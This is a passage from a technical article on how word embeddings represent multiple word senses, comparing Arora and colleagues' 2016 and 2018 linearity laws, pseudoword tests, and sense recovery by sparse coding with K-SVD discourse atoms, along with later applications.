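v_w ≈ α v₁ + β v₂, with α = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and β = f₂/(f₁ + f₂)

This proof works even if the senses are related or their vectors are not at right angles. But it requires Theorem 1 to hold for the ambiguous word as well as for each sense, and the underlying model makes this difficult. If both senses follow the model's exponential rule, the probability of the ambiguous word under topic c is proportional to exp(c · v₁) + exp(c · v₂), and in general no single vector v makes exp(c · v) equal to that sum for every topic.

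The frequency weights are exact for the average context, but applying them to the vector that GloVe or word2vec learns requires another assumption. The regression on held-out words supports this assumption only roughly, because its high cosine is an average over words in general, and a small error in the whole vector can be a large error in the contribution of a rare sense.

In a later passage of the final paper, Arora and colleagues still mention low-order terms involving the logarithm, left over from the earlier law, although Theorem 2 contains no such terms.

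### How far apart the two laws are

For two words with a frequency ratio of 10, the 2016 weights are 1 and 0.5, while the 2018 weights are 0.91 and 0.09. Finding a sense depends on the ratio of the two weights, because the overall length of the vector doesn't affect cosines. That ratio is 2 for the 2016 weights and 10 for the 2018 weights. The table shows the cosine between the merged vector and the vector of the rarer sense, assuming the sense vectors are at right angles and equally long.

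| Frequency ratio r | 2016 weights | Cosine with rarer sense | 2018 weights | Cosine with rarer sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1, 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02 |

Cosines between random vectors in 300 dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.06. In a vocabulary of 60,000 words with random vectors, about 2,500 would have a cosine above 0.10 with *tie* by chance, and almost none would reach 0.45. At a ratio of 10, a search for the directions closest to the vector for *tie* would therefore easily find the rarer sense under the 2016 law, but thousands of unrelated words would be just as close under the 2018 law.

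Rarer senses tend to have shorter vectors, so they contribute less to the word's vector than their weights alone would imply. Zhou and Bollegala (2022), in *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings*, trained GloVe and word2vec on the hand-labelled corpus SemCor, with each labelled sense as a separate token. The squared length of a sense's vector rose with the logarithm of the sense's frequency, with a correlation of about 0.44 for both methods. The 2015 model predicts the same relationship for words. Both laws assume that the sense vectors have equal lengths. If the rarer sense's vector is 20 percent shorter, the cosines at a ratio of 10 fall from 0.45 to 0.37 and from 0.10 to 0.08.

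### Why the logarithm favours rare senses

As with *shirt* and *tie*, PMI averages the senses' ratios by frequency before taking the logarithm. Suppose a sense accounts for 10 percent of a word's uses and has a PMI of 5 with some context word, which means that the two occur together e⁵, or 148, times as often as chance predicts. Suppose also that the context word has a PMI of 0 with the other sense. Its PMI with the undivided word is

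log(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.8

Averaging the two PMI values by frequency would give only 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. The logarithm compresses large ratios, so dividing a ratio of 148 by ten still leaves more than half of the PMI. Occasional use of a word in a very distinctive context therefore clearly affects its PMI values.

The size of this effect depends on how strong the association is. The next table repeats the calculation for other PMI values. In each row, the context word has the stated PMI with one sense and 0 with the other. The weight is the ratio of the context word's PMI with the undivided word to the stated PMI.

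| PMI with the sense | Weight if the sense has 10% of uses | Weight if the sense has 90% of uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

For weak associations, the weights approach the frequency shares of Theorem 2, because log(1 + y) is close to y when y is small. For strong associations, they approach the 2016 law, in which the more common sense keeps nearly all its weight and the rarer sense loses a fixed amount of PMI. Both laws approximate the same formula. A word has only one vector for all its neighbours, so the trained weights should depend on whether training emphasizes weak or strong associations.

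The table M that Karkada and colleagues derived for word2vec-like models gives rare senses even more weight in this example, because its entries level off at 2. A context word whose ratio with the rare sense is 148 has an entry of 1.97 with that sense and 1.76 with the undivided word. For that context word, the rare sense would need a weight of 0.89, although it makes up only a tenth of the uses.

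The 2016 law can't hold for senses as close as painting a wall and painting a mural. Suppose the occurrences of a word with a single meaning are labelled at random as sense 1 or sense 2. Both "senses" have the same PMI values as the whole word, so a method that fits PMI gives all three the same vector, and the weights must add up to 1. Frequency shares always do, but the 2016 weights for a ratio of 10 add up to 1.5. Arora and colleagues derived the law for unrelated words, and their experiment merged random pairs, so neither covers related senses.

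In practice, randomly splitting a word's occurrences into separate tokens doesn't give those tokens exactly the same vector. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) split words in a Wikipedia corpus into tokens of decreasing frequency. Half of the occurrences of *cat*, for example, became one token, a quarter became a second, and so on, so all the tokens had roughly the same contexts. They trained the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The more frequent tokens had longer vectors, and the vectors' direction changed gradually with frequency. A sense vector therefore depends partly on how often the sense occurs, so a formula that combines sense vectors with fixed directions can only be approximate.

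### Testing the frequency weights on pseudowords

For the 2018 paper, Arora and colleagues merged many random pairs of words into pseudowords at once. They trained vectors for the pseudowords while keeping all other words' vectors fixed, then compared each result with the vector that Theorem 2 predicts from the two original vectors. They report the cosine and a relative error, which is the squared distance between the learned and predicted vectors divided by the squared length of the predicted vector. They tested GloVe and squared norm (SN), the group's 2015 method.

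| Pairs merged | GloVe cosine | GloVe relative error | SN cosine | SN relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With 30,000 pairs, the procedure merges 60,000 words, nearly the entire vocabulary. Most neighbours of a pseudoword are then pseudowords too, so the original vectors are no longer good estimates of its sense vectors, and a weaker match is unsurprising. But that change in neighbours can hardly explain why the SN cosine dropped to 0.72 at 1,000 pairs, because only a few percent of the vocabulary changed and GloVe's cosine stayed at 0.91.

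A footnote describes another version of the test for word2vec, in which the authors trained all the vectors from scratch on the altered corpus. They used the unmerged words to find a linear map from the new vectors to the old ones and applied it to the pseudowords. The resulting vectors had cosines of 0.86 to 0.92 with the predictions, and relative errors of 0.20 to 0.32.

These cosines are good evidence that a merged vector is close to some weighted sum of the originals, but much weaker evidence for the particular weights. When one word is far more common than the other, both laws predict a vector close to the more common word's vector, and almost any weight for the rarer word will give a high cosine. When the two words are equally common, both laws predict the same direction.

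By a rough calculation, the cosine can be high even when the predicted weights are wrong. The calculation assumes that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in the vocabulary, and that the original vectors are equally long and at right angles. Under these assumptions, half of all random pairs have a frequency ratio below 2, and a tenth have a ratio above 10. If the merged vectors followed the 2016 weights exactly, their average cosine with the predictions of Theorem 2 would be about 0.97, higher than any cosine in the table. If they followed Theorem 2 exactly, their average cosine with a prediction that ignored the rarer word would be about 0.88.

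The relative error is more informative because it takes length into account. For two equally common words, the 2018 law predicts half the sum of their vectors, while the formula measured in 2016 gives the full sum. If the 2016 formula held, the learned vector would be twice as long as the 2018 law predicts, a relative error of 1. Under the same assumptions as before, the average over random pairs would be roughly 0.6, about double the error found with 10 pairs. This favours the 2018 weights over the 2016 formula.

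The measured average relative error of 0.29 to 0.32 doesn't clearly rule out logarithmic weights, though. The version derived from PMI uses log(1 + r) instead of log r, and gives each of two equally common words a weight of about 0.85 rather than 1. With these weights, the average relative error would be about 0.4, not far above the measured range. Separating the laws properly would require grouping the pairs by frequency ratio and estimating both weights in each group, as the 2016 experiment did.

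Pseudowords made from random pairs of words resemble homonyms, such as *bank*, more than words with related senses. Testing pairs with similar meanings would show whether the weights add up to something closer to 1, as they must when the two senses are identical.

### Testing real senses with dictionary definitions

The second test in the 2018 paper uses real senses from WordNet, a hand-compiled dictionary database that gives a definition and example sentences for each sense of a word. For each sense, Arora and colleagues computed the SIF embedding of this text and multiplied it by the matrix A to get an approximate sense vector. They then measured the cosine between the word's ordinary vector and the subspace spanned by its sense vectors.

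The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method, far above the roughly 0.1 expected by chance with three senses. This is a strong result given that each sense vector comes from about a paragraph of text, while normal training would use thousands of occurrences.

However, the test provides no evidence about the weights. It measures the distance to a subspace by choosing whichever weights bring the sum closest to the word's vector, and these may be far from the frequency shares, or even negative. The test also doesn't require every sense to contribute. If the vector for the most common sense has a cosine of 0.7 with the word's vector, the span will have a cosine of at least 0.7, even if the other sense vectors are useless.

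Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because a word's definitions contain related words and WordNet's example sentences usually contain the word itself. Unless someone removes the word from those sentences, its own vector becomes part of the sense vectors. Definitions of a different word on a similar subject would be a stronger baseline.

### Independent evidence on rare senses

Wilson and Schakel made the earliest controlled measurement that bears on the weights. They posted their paper in October 2015, about three months before the first version of Arora and colleagues' paper. In one experiment, they kept a token's frequency constant but placed a growing share of its occurrences at random positions in the corpus. The random occurrences act like a second sense that has a PMI of 0 with every neighbour. As their share increased, the token's vector turned smoothly from the original word's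 vector towards a small vector perpendicular to it, and its length fell roughly linearly.

Frequency weights predict a straight line. Under the PMI formula, a word whose typical neighbours have a PMI of 5 would keep 86 percent of its weight when half of its occurrences were random, and the length would fall steeply only when nearly all of them were. The result therefore favours the 2018 law, at least for this version of word2vec. This evidence is indirect, though, because Wilson and Schakel measured the length of the whole vector, not the weights, and random positions lack the distinctive neighbours of a real sense.

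Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, came closer to measuring the weights on real words. They used the links in Wikipedia articles to label each linked noun with the class of thing it refers to. A link from *apple* may lead to a page about the fruit or the company, so the word gets the classes "food" and "organization". They used 34 classes and a corpus of 550 million tokens, far more than SemCor. They trained one vector for the word *apple*, and separate vectors for *apple* as a food and as an organization.

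They then added up the sense vectors in two ways, once with a weight of 1 for every sense and once with the frequency shares of Theorem 2 as weights. For each kind of vector, they trained classifiers to detect all of a word's classes, including the rare ones. The table gives the results of this test and two others, which were deciding whether a word has one class or several and identifying what a name refers to in a particular sentence. Each classifier in the first two tests was a small neural network. The first column is the F1 score, which combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of true classes found.

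| Vector for the word | Finding all classes (F1) | One class or several (accuracy) | Identifying names in sentences (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense vectors with equal weights | 0.844 | 97.1% | 61.6 |
| Ordinary word vector | 0.790 | 81.2% | 64.6 |
| Sense vectors weighted by frequency | 0.763 | 81.1% | 65.4 |

The ordinary vector scored between the two sums on finding all of a word's classes. With a neural network as the classifier, this held for every vector size and both variants of word2vec. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that training gives rare senses more weight than their share of uses, but less than equal weight. The 2016 weights also lie between these extremes, since they give a sense half the weight of one ten times as common. But the ordinary vector's scores were closer to those of the frequency-weighted sum, and the two were practically tied on telling ambiguous words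 from unambiguous ones.

Many different weights could produce the same classifier score, so the score doesn't measure α and β. If more common senses have longer vectors, as Zhou and Bollegala found, they also contribute more to the sum even when the weights are equal. The order of the scores is therefore more reliable than any weights estimated from them.

In the same experiments, rare senses were harder to detect. With ordinary vectors, the share of classes the classifier found dropped sharply once a class accounted for less than 30 percent of a word's uses. With frequency weights, the drop began earlier, at 40 percent. With equal weights, the classifier still found about 90 percent of the classes that made up 30 percent of a word's uses. For words with more than three classes, it found only 60 to 70 percent of them from the ordinary vector.

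Small weights don't cause all of these failures. Even with equal weights, the classifier did worse on rare senses, probably because it takes many occurrences to learn a good sense vector. Training on more text doesn't necessarily help. On a smaller set of words, GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion tokens scored 0.685, while the ordinary vectors trained on the 550-million-token corpus scored 0.715 and the sums with equal weights scored 0.767.

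An earlier test on artificial text points to the same limit. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (2016) used a simple grammar to generate 100,000 sentences with two types of context, which served as two meanings. A classifier could recognize both meanings from a single vector but had trouble when one was much more frequent.

Some studies of ambiguous words are consistent with both laws for the weights. *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (2018) presents a method that finds a word's most common sense by assuming that this sense's vector is the closest to the word's own. Both laws predict this, so the method would work under either.

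Beekhuizen, Cui and Stevenson (2019), in *Representing lexical ambiguity in prototype models of lexical semantics*, tested whether word2vec can be used to identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. In half of a corpus, they merged each of 100 pairs of words, such as *pizza* and *water*, into a single word, and they repeated this with two more sets of pairs. In the other half, word2vec identified the original word from its context 85 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common word would have been right 73 percent of the time. Word2vec was also more accurate than that guess for pairs with very unequal frequencies.

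This success doesn't depend on what the merged vector contains, because Beekhuizen and colleagues compared only the average vector of the surrounding words with the original vectors for *pizza* and *water*. A smaller experiment with artificial sentences is more relevant because it did use the ambiguous word's vector. In that experiment, the word *break* had three meanings, one making up two thirds of its uses and the others a sixth each. In contexts for the rarer meanings, the vector for *break* matched the context about as well as the vector for an unambiguous synonym did. A single vector can therefore represent a fairly rare sense when the vocabulary is small and the contexts are distinct.

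Giving rare senses more weight also makes the vectors worse for some tasks. The last column of the table shows how well a classifier using the vectors identifies names in sentences, and there the order of the three methods is reversed. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues give the example of *Friday*, which nearly always refers to the day but is also part of the name of a mountain. In a sentence about an announcement made on a Friday, the classifier labelled the word a location when the senses had equal weights, but correctly labelled it a time when they were weighted by frequency. This reversed order also held on four other tasks, including judging whether a review is positive, except for a tie on one.

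## Recovering senses by sparse coding

The vector for *tie* can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so Arora and colleagues decompose the vectors of all words at once. The garment sense of *tie* appears in similar text to *shoe* and *jacket*, so a direction that contributes to the vector for *tie* through this sense should also contribute to the vectors for those words.

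### A shared stock of directions

Arora and colleagues look for m vectors of length 1, the discourse atoms A₁, …, A_m, such that every word w in the vocabulary satisfies

v_w = α_w,1 A₁ + α_w,2 A₂ + … + α_w,m A_m + η_w

At most k of a word's weights can be nonzero, and η_w is the remaining error. All words share the same atoms, but each has its own weights. The best solution minimizes the sum of ‖η_w‖² over all words. This technique, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, came from neuroscience and image processing.

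Both limits are necessary. With k = 300, almost any 300 atoms could be combined to reproduce every word's vector exactly. If m equalled the number of words, each word could have an atom pointing the same way as its vector, and the error would be zero, but we would learn nothing about senses.

Arora and colleagues use the discourse model to justify using atoms in place of sense vectors. In this model, a topic vector c makes a word likely if the word's vector has a large inner product with c. A clothing topic should make *shoe*, *jacket* and the garment sense of *tie* likely, so its vector should have a large inner product with v_tie1. When they fitted the model to Wikipedia, a typical topic vector concentrated its probability on only about 100 words, so a single direction can describe a narrow subject.

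The substitution omits the part of v_tie1 that distinguishes ties from trousers. That part ends up in the error η_w or in the weight of another atom.

### How K-SVD finds the atoms

Even when the atoms are known, finding the sparsest combination that fits a vector is NP-hard, so the known exact methods become impractical as the number of atoms grows. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proposed an approximate algorithm that alternates between choosing the weights and improving the atoms. Arora and colleagues used this algorithm, and *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works on word vectors.

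The algorithm starts from random atoms. To choose the weights, it usually relies on a greedy procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit, which handles each word separately:

1. Find the atom whose direction is closest to the word's vector, and give it the weight that fits best.
2. Subtract this contribution from the vector to get the residual, the part still to be explained.
3. Find the atom closest to the residual and add it to the selection.
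4. Recompute the weights of all the selected atoms together, and repeat from step 2 until the word has k atoms.

The algorithm then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes only the vectors of words that currently use it and subtracts the contributions of their other atoms, leaving the part of each vector that this atom must fit. A singular value decomposition of these remainders gives the single direction, and one weight per word, that fit them with the smallest squared error. These replace the old atom and its weights. Words that did not use the atom stay as they were, so no word ends up with more than k atoms.

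After updating every atom, the algorithm chooses the weights again and repeats the process. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues ran at most ten rounds. An atom update never increases the total error, because keeping the old atom is an option, but the greedy choice of weights might. Different random starts can therefore lead to different atoms.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose word vectors have only two entries, and the three atoms start at A₁ = (1, 0), A₂ = (0, 1) and A₃ = (0.6, −0.8). Let the vector for *tie* be (3, 4). Since A₃ = 0.6A₁ − 0.8A₂, the equation

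(3, 4) = (3 − 0.6t) A₁ + (4 + 0.8t) A₂ + t A₃

holds for every number t, so there are infinitely many ways to split the vector. If *tie* may use only two atoms, three ways remain: 3A₁ + 4A₂, 8A₂ + 5A₃ and 6A₁ − 5A₃.

The inner products of (3, 4) with the atoms are 3, 4 and −1.4, so the greedy procedure selects A₂ with a weight of 4. This leaves a residual of (3, 0), whose inner products with the atoms are 3, 0 and 1.8, so it selects A₁ next. The result is 3A₁ + 4A₂.

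We now add two clothing words, *trousers* at (4, 1) and *blouse* at (3, 2), and let each use only one atom. Both select A₁. The algorithm updates A₁ using these two vectors and the remainder of *tie* after subtracting 4A₂, which is (3, 0). The old A₁ accounts only for the first entries, so the squared error is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. The best direction for the three vectors is about (0.95, 0.30), which reduces the error to 1.9.

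A₁ has turned 17 degrees towards the clothing words. If A₂ does not change, the next round fits *tie* exactly again, but with weights of 3.14 and 3.07 instead of 3 and 4. *Trousers* and *blouse* have changed how the algorithm divides *tie*, a division that the vector for *tie* alone could not have determined.

The example is too small to show the effect of sparsity, because in two dimensions any two atoms that point in different directions fit *tie* perfectly. In 300 dimensions, five atoms nearly always leave an error, and some sets of five fit much better than others.

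### Clusters that overlap

Aharon and colleagues present their algorithm as a generalization of k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Sparse coding does the same if each word has one atom with its weight fixed at 1. If the weight can vary, the clusters depend on the vectors' direction and not on their length. With several atoms per word, the clusters overlap, so *tie* can share one cluster with *trousers* and another with *scoreline*.

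Older methods of word sense induction also use clustering, but they group the words found near *tie* in the corpus and repeat the process for each ambiguous word. Sparse coding uses the corpus only to train the vectors, then finds clusters for the whole vocabulary together, so the garment sense of *tie* comes with a list of related words. According to the 2016 version of the paper, methods that cluster a graph of neighbouring words are orders of magnitude slower.

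Atoms also resemble the topics in a topic model, which describes a topic as a probability distribution over words and a document as a mixture of topics. An atom gives a distribution over words too, if we use it as the topic vector c in the exponential rule. But a standard topic model finds topics using the words that occur in each document, while sparse coding finds atoms using the word vectors and treats each word as a mixture of atoms.

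The objective allows negative weights, but nearly all the weights that Arora and colleagues found were positive. They suggest this is because the topics in which a word appears explain its use better than the topics in which it does not. The positive weights fit the Linearity Assertion, which requires weights of zero or more.

They also observed that the atoms for a given word usually point in quite different directions. But the greedy procedure makes this more likely. The residual is perpendicular to the atoms already selected, so another atom close to a selected one will have only a small inner product with the residual.

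### Choosing 2,000 atoms and five per word

The main experiments used 300-dimensional vectors for about 60,000 words, trained with the group's own method on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The best results came from about 2,000 atoms and k = 5, where k is the number of atoms per word. With these settings, an average of 150 words share each atom, so an atom cannot adapt to the peculiarities of one word.

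To choose the number of atoms, Arora and colleagues ran K-SVD several times from different random starts. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another, and merging the duplicates from two runs left about as many atoms as a single run. This suggests that the atoms reflect something stable in the vectors, but it does not establish that they correspond to senses, since the stability could have another cause.

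Around 100 atoms looked meaningless and were discarded. Some appeared in the sums for very many words, while others had no words nearby. The rest have recognizable subjects. The words nearest to one are *instagram*, *twitter* and *facebook*, and those nearest to another include *membrane*, *mitochondria* and *cytosol*. A third is near words for actions done with the hands, such as *slapping*, *pulling* and *plucking*.

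Increasing k, the number of atoms per word, improves the fit but adds noise, because some of the weights then have to be small. If a word's k atoms are roughly perpendicular, the squares of their weights add up to no more than the squared length of the word's vector. The smallest weight is therefore at most 1/√k of the vector's length, which is 0.45 for k = 5 and 0.22 for k = 20. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.2 with it. With k = 20, even equal weights would barely exceed this chance level, and real weights are unequal, so the smallest is lower still.

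Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues saw the same trade-off on a different corpus. When they allowed more atoms per word, the atoms accounted for more of the word vectors, but the words near each atom had less in common. Arora and colleagues also tried giving frequent words more atoms, on the theory that they have more senses, and found no improvement.

### The atoms for *tie* and *spring*

The 2016 version of the paper lists the five atoms for two ambiguous words. The table shows the four words closest to each atom, with the meaning that seems to fit best.

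| Word | Nearest words to the atom | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt | garment |
| tie | season, teams, winning, league | sports result |
| tie | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching | drawn match |
| tie | wires, cables, wiring, electrical | perhaps fastening |
| tie | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto | none |
| spring | beginning, until, months, earlier | season |
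| spring | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers | metal coil |
| spring | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant | season |
| spring | creek, brook, river, fork | source of water |
| spring | humid, winters, summers, ppen | season |

Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes, as in these lists. The opera atom is clearly wrong for *tie*. The climate atom for *spring* is easier to defend, although it includes *ppen*, which is not a word.

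The other atoms do not match the senses one to one either. The season sense of *spring* is spread over three atoms, for dates, flowers and climate, while the jumping sense has none. *Tie* has two atoms for sport. Of its three senses in the original thought experiment, the garment and the drawn match clearly have atoms, but the physical act of tying has only the atom for electrical cables.

### Broader topics and example sentences

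Atoms for related subjects point in similar directions. For example, the atoms for jazz, rock and country music are closer to each other than to any atom about mathematics. To find broader topics, Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to the atoms, building each from at most two of 200 new vectors. The atom whose nearest words include *amino*, *acids* and *peptide* is roughly a sum of a vector for biology and one for chemistry.

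This similarity between atoms also makes the greedy procedure less reliable. Aharon and colleagues note that such procedures recover the correct combination if it is sparse enough, but how sparse it must be depends on the dictionary. When several atoms are nearly parallel, a small error in a word's vector can make the procedure select the wrong one.

The atoms can also be used to find sentences that illustrate a word's senses, like the examples in a dictionary. The 2016 version collects the atoms for the word and its inflected forms, usually 10 to 20. It represents each sentence by the three-dimensional subspace that best fits the vectors of its words, and scores the sentence by how close that subspace is to one of the atoms. The top seven results for *ring* included sentences about an emerald ring, a wrestler's ring name, a ringing phone and a ring in abstract algebra, a sense that was missing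 from WordNet. Two others were about ring-shaped structures in plant cells and mushrooms, and illustrate much the same meaning in different subjects.

### The police lineup test

Accuracy is hard to judge from a few well-chosen examples, so Arora and colleagues designed a test with 200 ambiguous words and their 704 senses in WordNet. College students described each sense by eight related words taken from dictionary definitions and examples. For the tool or weapon called an *axe*, they chose *handle*, *harvest*, *cutting*, *split*, *tool*, *wood*, *battle* and *chop*. The program gets a word and a "lineup" of n senses, containing all the word's true senses and a random selection of senses from other words. It must pick the t senses most likely to belong to the word.

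For each atom of the word and its inflected forms, the program scores every sense in the lineup. The score measures how similar the sense's eight words are to the atom and to the word's own vector, after subtracting the average similarity for atoms or words in general. The two best senses for each atom become candidates, and the program returns the t highest-scoring candidates.

Precision is the share of the selected senses that are correct, and recall is the share of the true senses that the program finds. The table gives both for n = 20 and t = 4. The last row is calculated from the average of 3.5 senses per word.

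| Vectors used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own, 2018 version | 65% | 75% |
| The group's own, 2016 version | 63% | 70% |
| GloVe | 63% | 69% |
| word2vec, 2016 version | 61% | 65% |
| NNSE, an older sparse method | 40% | 47% |
| Random choice | 18% | 20% |

A word has 3.5 true senses on average, so choosing four gives a precision of at most 88 percent. Arora and colleagues also gave the test to graduate students in science and engineering. The program did about as well as the non-native speakers among them, who had used English for 7 to 10 years.

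The results for GloVe and NNSE are derived from the differences the paper reports. They are the same in both versions, so only the score for the group's own vectors improved. The method works on ordinary embeddings, with a modest loss.

The 2016 version also tested three existing programs that cluster a graph of words found near the ambiguous word. They did little better than chance, even with the best of several settings. Many of their clusters, such as *dog*, *dogs* and *breed* for the word *abstract*, had a clear subject but no connection to a dictionary sense. The programs' developers had built them to group web search results, where an irrelevant cluster does no harm, and Arora and colleagues did not try to adapt them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against clustering in general.

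The test is also easier than separating the senses of a word. Most of the wrong answers come from unrelated words, so a program can reject them by subject alone, without deciding whether two uses of *axe* differ in meaning. The score also includes the word's own vector, so the test does not isolate the contribution of the atoms. If that vector is a sum of sense vectors, it should be fairly similar to the words describing every common sense. Ranking the lineup by this similarity alone might already do well, but the 2016 comparison does not include that baseline.

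### Earlier sparse word vectors

NNSE, which did poorly in the lineup test, stands for non-negative sparse embedding. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced it in 2012 to make the individual entries of word vectors easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their atoms resemble the word clusters found earlier with NNSE.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied sparse coding to existing embeddings, including GloVe and word2vec. They expanded vectors of 300 numbers to 3,000 and penalized the sum of the absolute weights instead of setting a fixed limit on how many could be nonzero. For GloVe, 91 percent of the new entries were zero, which left about 270 nonzero entries per word. Arora and colleagues allow only five atoms per word, and 270 entries are too many to plausibly read as a list of senses.

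Faruqui and colleagues wanted vectors that were more useful and easier to interpret. The sparse vectors scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the originals across four types of vectors and seven tasks, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative. In another test, three judges had to pick the odd one out from five words, four with high values on the same entry and one with a low value. For example, *identity* did not belong with *naval*, *industrial*, *technological* and *marine*. The judges were right 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

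Arora and colleagues added the use of sparse coding to separate senses, and a model of text that explains why the directions correspond to topics. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019) later obtained interpretable "word factors" from several embedding methods by requiring all weights to be zero or positive. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) extended the approach to vectors inside language models.

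### Topics in place of meanings

Atoms describe fairly narrow topics, but they are too coarse to separate all the senses of words. The 200 words in the lineup test alone have 704 senses in WordNet, more than a third of the number of atoms. Two senses from the same subject often share an atom. In British football, for example, a *tie* can be a drawn match or any match in a knockout competition, and both meanings occur near *goalless* and *replay*. Conversely, one sense can have several atoms, as with *spring*, where one meaning occurs in three subjects.

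Every word gets up to five atoms, however many senses it has, so we cannot tell from the number of atoms whether a word is ambiguous. If a word has only one meaning, the extra atoms represent related subjects or noise, and five atoms are too few to cover a word with eight meanings. Arora and colleagues suggest showing a person the 20 closest atoms, which usually include the senses missing from the first five. People are better at recognizing senses than at listing them all. The method works better for nouns than for other parts of speech.

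Sparse coding can easily miss a rare sense even when a suitable atom exists. Under the 2018 frequency weights, a sense that accounts for a tenth of a word's uses is hard to distinguish from a chance similarity, so sparse coding could select an irrelevant atom instead. This may be why *tie* was assigned an atom for opera singers.

Hanselowski and Gurevych (2019), in *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space*, question whether a word has a definite list of parts. They argue that meanings form a continuum, because metaphor and vagueness blur the boundaries between them. They accept that a word's vector is a sum, but allow infinitely many ways to divide it. In their framework, a vector δ can be part of a word's vector v if δ · v is at least ‖δ‖², and the meaning of δ is whatever the words containing it have in common.

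They find such parts by comparing selected words. The part shared by *November*, *December*, *September* and *May* also belongs to the other eight months and to no other word. After they remove what *Spain* shares with four other countries, the rest of its vector also belongs to *Barcelona* and *Madrid*. These parts are attributes, such as being a month, and even a word with only one sense has many of them. Sparse coding can also divide a vector by attribute, since its objective rewards any direction that many words share, whether or not it corresponds to a separate sense.

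### Discourse atoms in death records and interviews

The best-documented later applications use atoms as topics rather than as word senses. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues trained 200-dimensional word2vec vectors on written accounts of more than 300,000 violent deaths in the United States, then ran K-SVD with five atoms per word. To find the topic of a passage, they computed its SIF embedding, subtracted the direction common to all passages, and took the closest atom.

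They tried between 15 and 2,000 atoms and settled on 225. Beyond that, the lists of words closest to different atoms began to overlap heavily, and the fit improved only slowly. The right number of atoms therefore depends on the corpus and the purpose, and 2,000 is not a general property of language. The 225 atoms accounted for 63 percent of the variance in the word vectors, leaving more than a third unexplained. They still reflect real structure, because by a rough calculation, five of 225 random directions would capture only about a sixth of the squared length of a random vector.

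Some of the topics were more specific than the categories in the official database. One covered preparations for death, with words such as *deeds*, *burial* and *prepaid_funeral*, and another covered days when everything had seemed fine. Topics closer to words like *she* and *woman* than to *he* and *man* were more common in accounts of female victims, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

For comparison, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues (2022) fitted latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model, to the same accounts. The average cosine between the top 25 words of a topic was 0.58 for the atoms and 0.18 for LDA. This measure favours the atoms, since their top words are by definition the ones closest to a single vector. The researchers claim only that their method finds narrower topics, not that it is better in general. LDA also gave uninterpretable topics until they removed very common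 words, a step the atoms did not need.

Hardie, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues (2024), in *TALK OF FAMILY*, applied the same method to 1,396 interviews with American adults. They compared whole interviews using 75 topics and individual lines using 200, and found that people without a college degree talked more about family. They illustrate atoms with the word *ring*, which might combine atoms for jewellery, sport and sound. But their measurements depend only on which atoms are close to a passage. Neither this study nor the one on violent deaths used the weights that divide each word among its atoms.

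## Learning one vector per sense, and how the two approaches compare

Sparse coding is a way to find senses in existing word vectors. Older methods sort each word's occurrences in the corpus into groups and learn a separate vector for each group. Arora and colleagues tested their atoms against several of these multi-prototype embeddings.

The usual argument for giving each sense its own vector is geometric. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar et al., 2015) gives the example of *plant*, whose single vector has to be near both *pollen* and *refinery*. By the triangle inequality, the distance between *pollen* and *refinery* is at most the sum of their distances to *plant*, so these two unrelated words must also be close to each other.

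The argument is weaker than it seems if a word's vector is the sum of its sense vectors. The sum of two equally long vectors at right angles is 45 degrees from each, so *pollen* and *refinery* can both be that close to the sum and still be at right angles to each other. However, a single vector is less similar to each sense when the word has more senses. If the sense vectors are equally long and at right angles, its cosine with each is 0.71 for two senses, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five.

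### Clustering contexts before training

Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, proposed the basic method. A program collects the contexts of a word, represents each as a vector, clusters these vectors, and keeps one vector per cluster. At the time, most word vectors were long lists of counts or similar scores, mostly zeros.

Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, adapted the idea to short, dense vectors. Their procedure has three stages:

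1. Train an ordinary embedding, with one vector per word.
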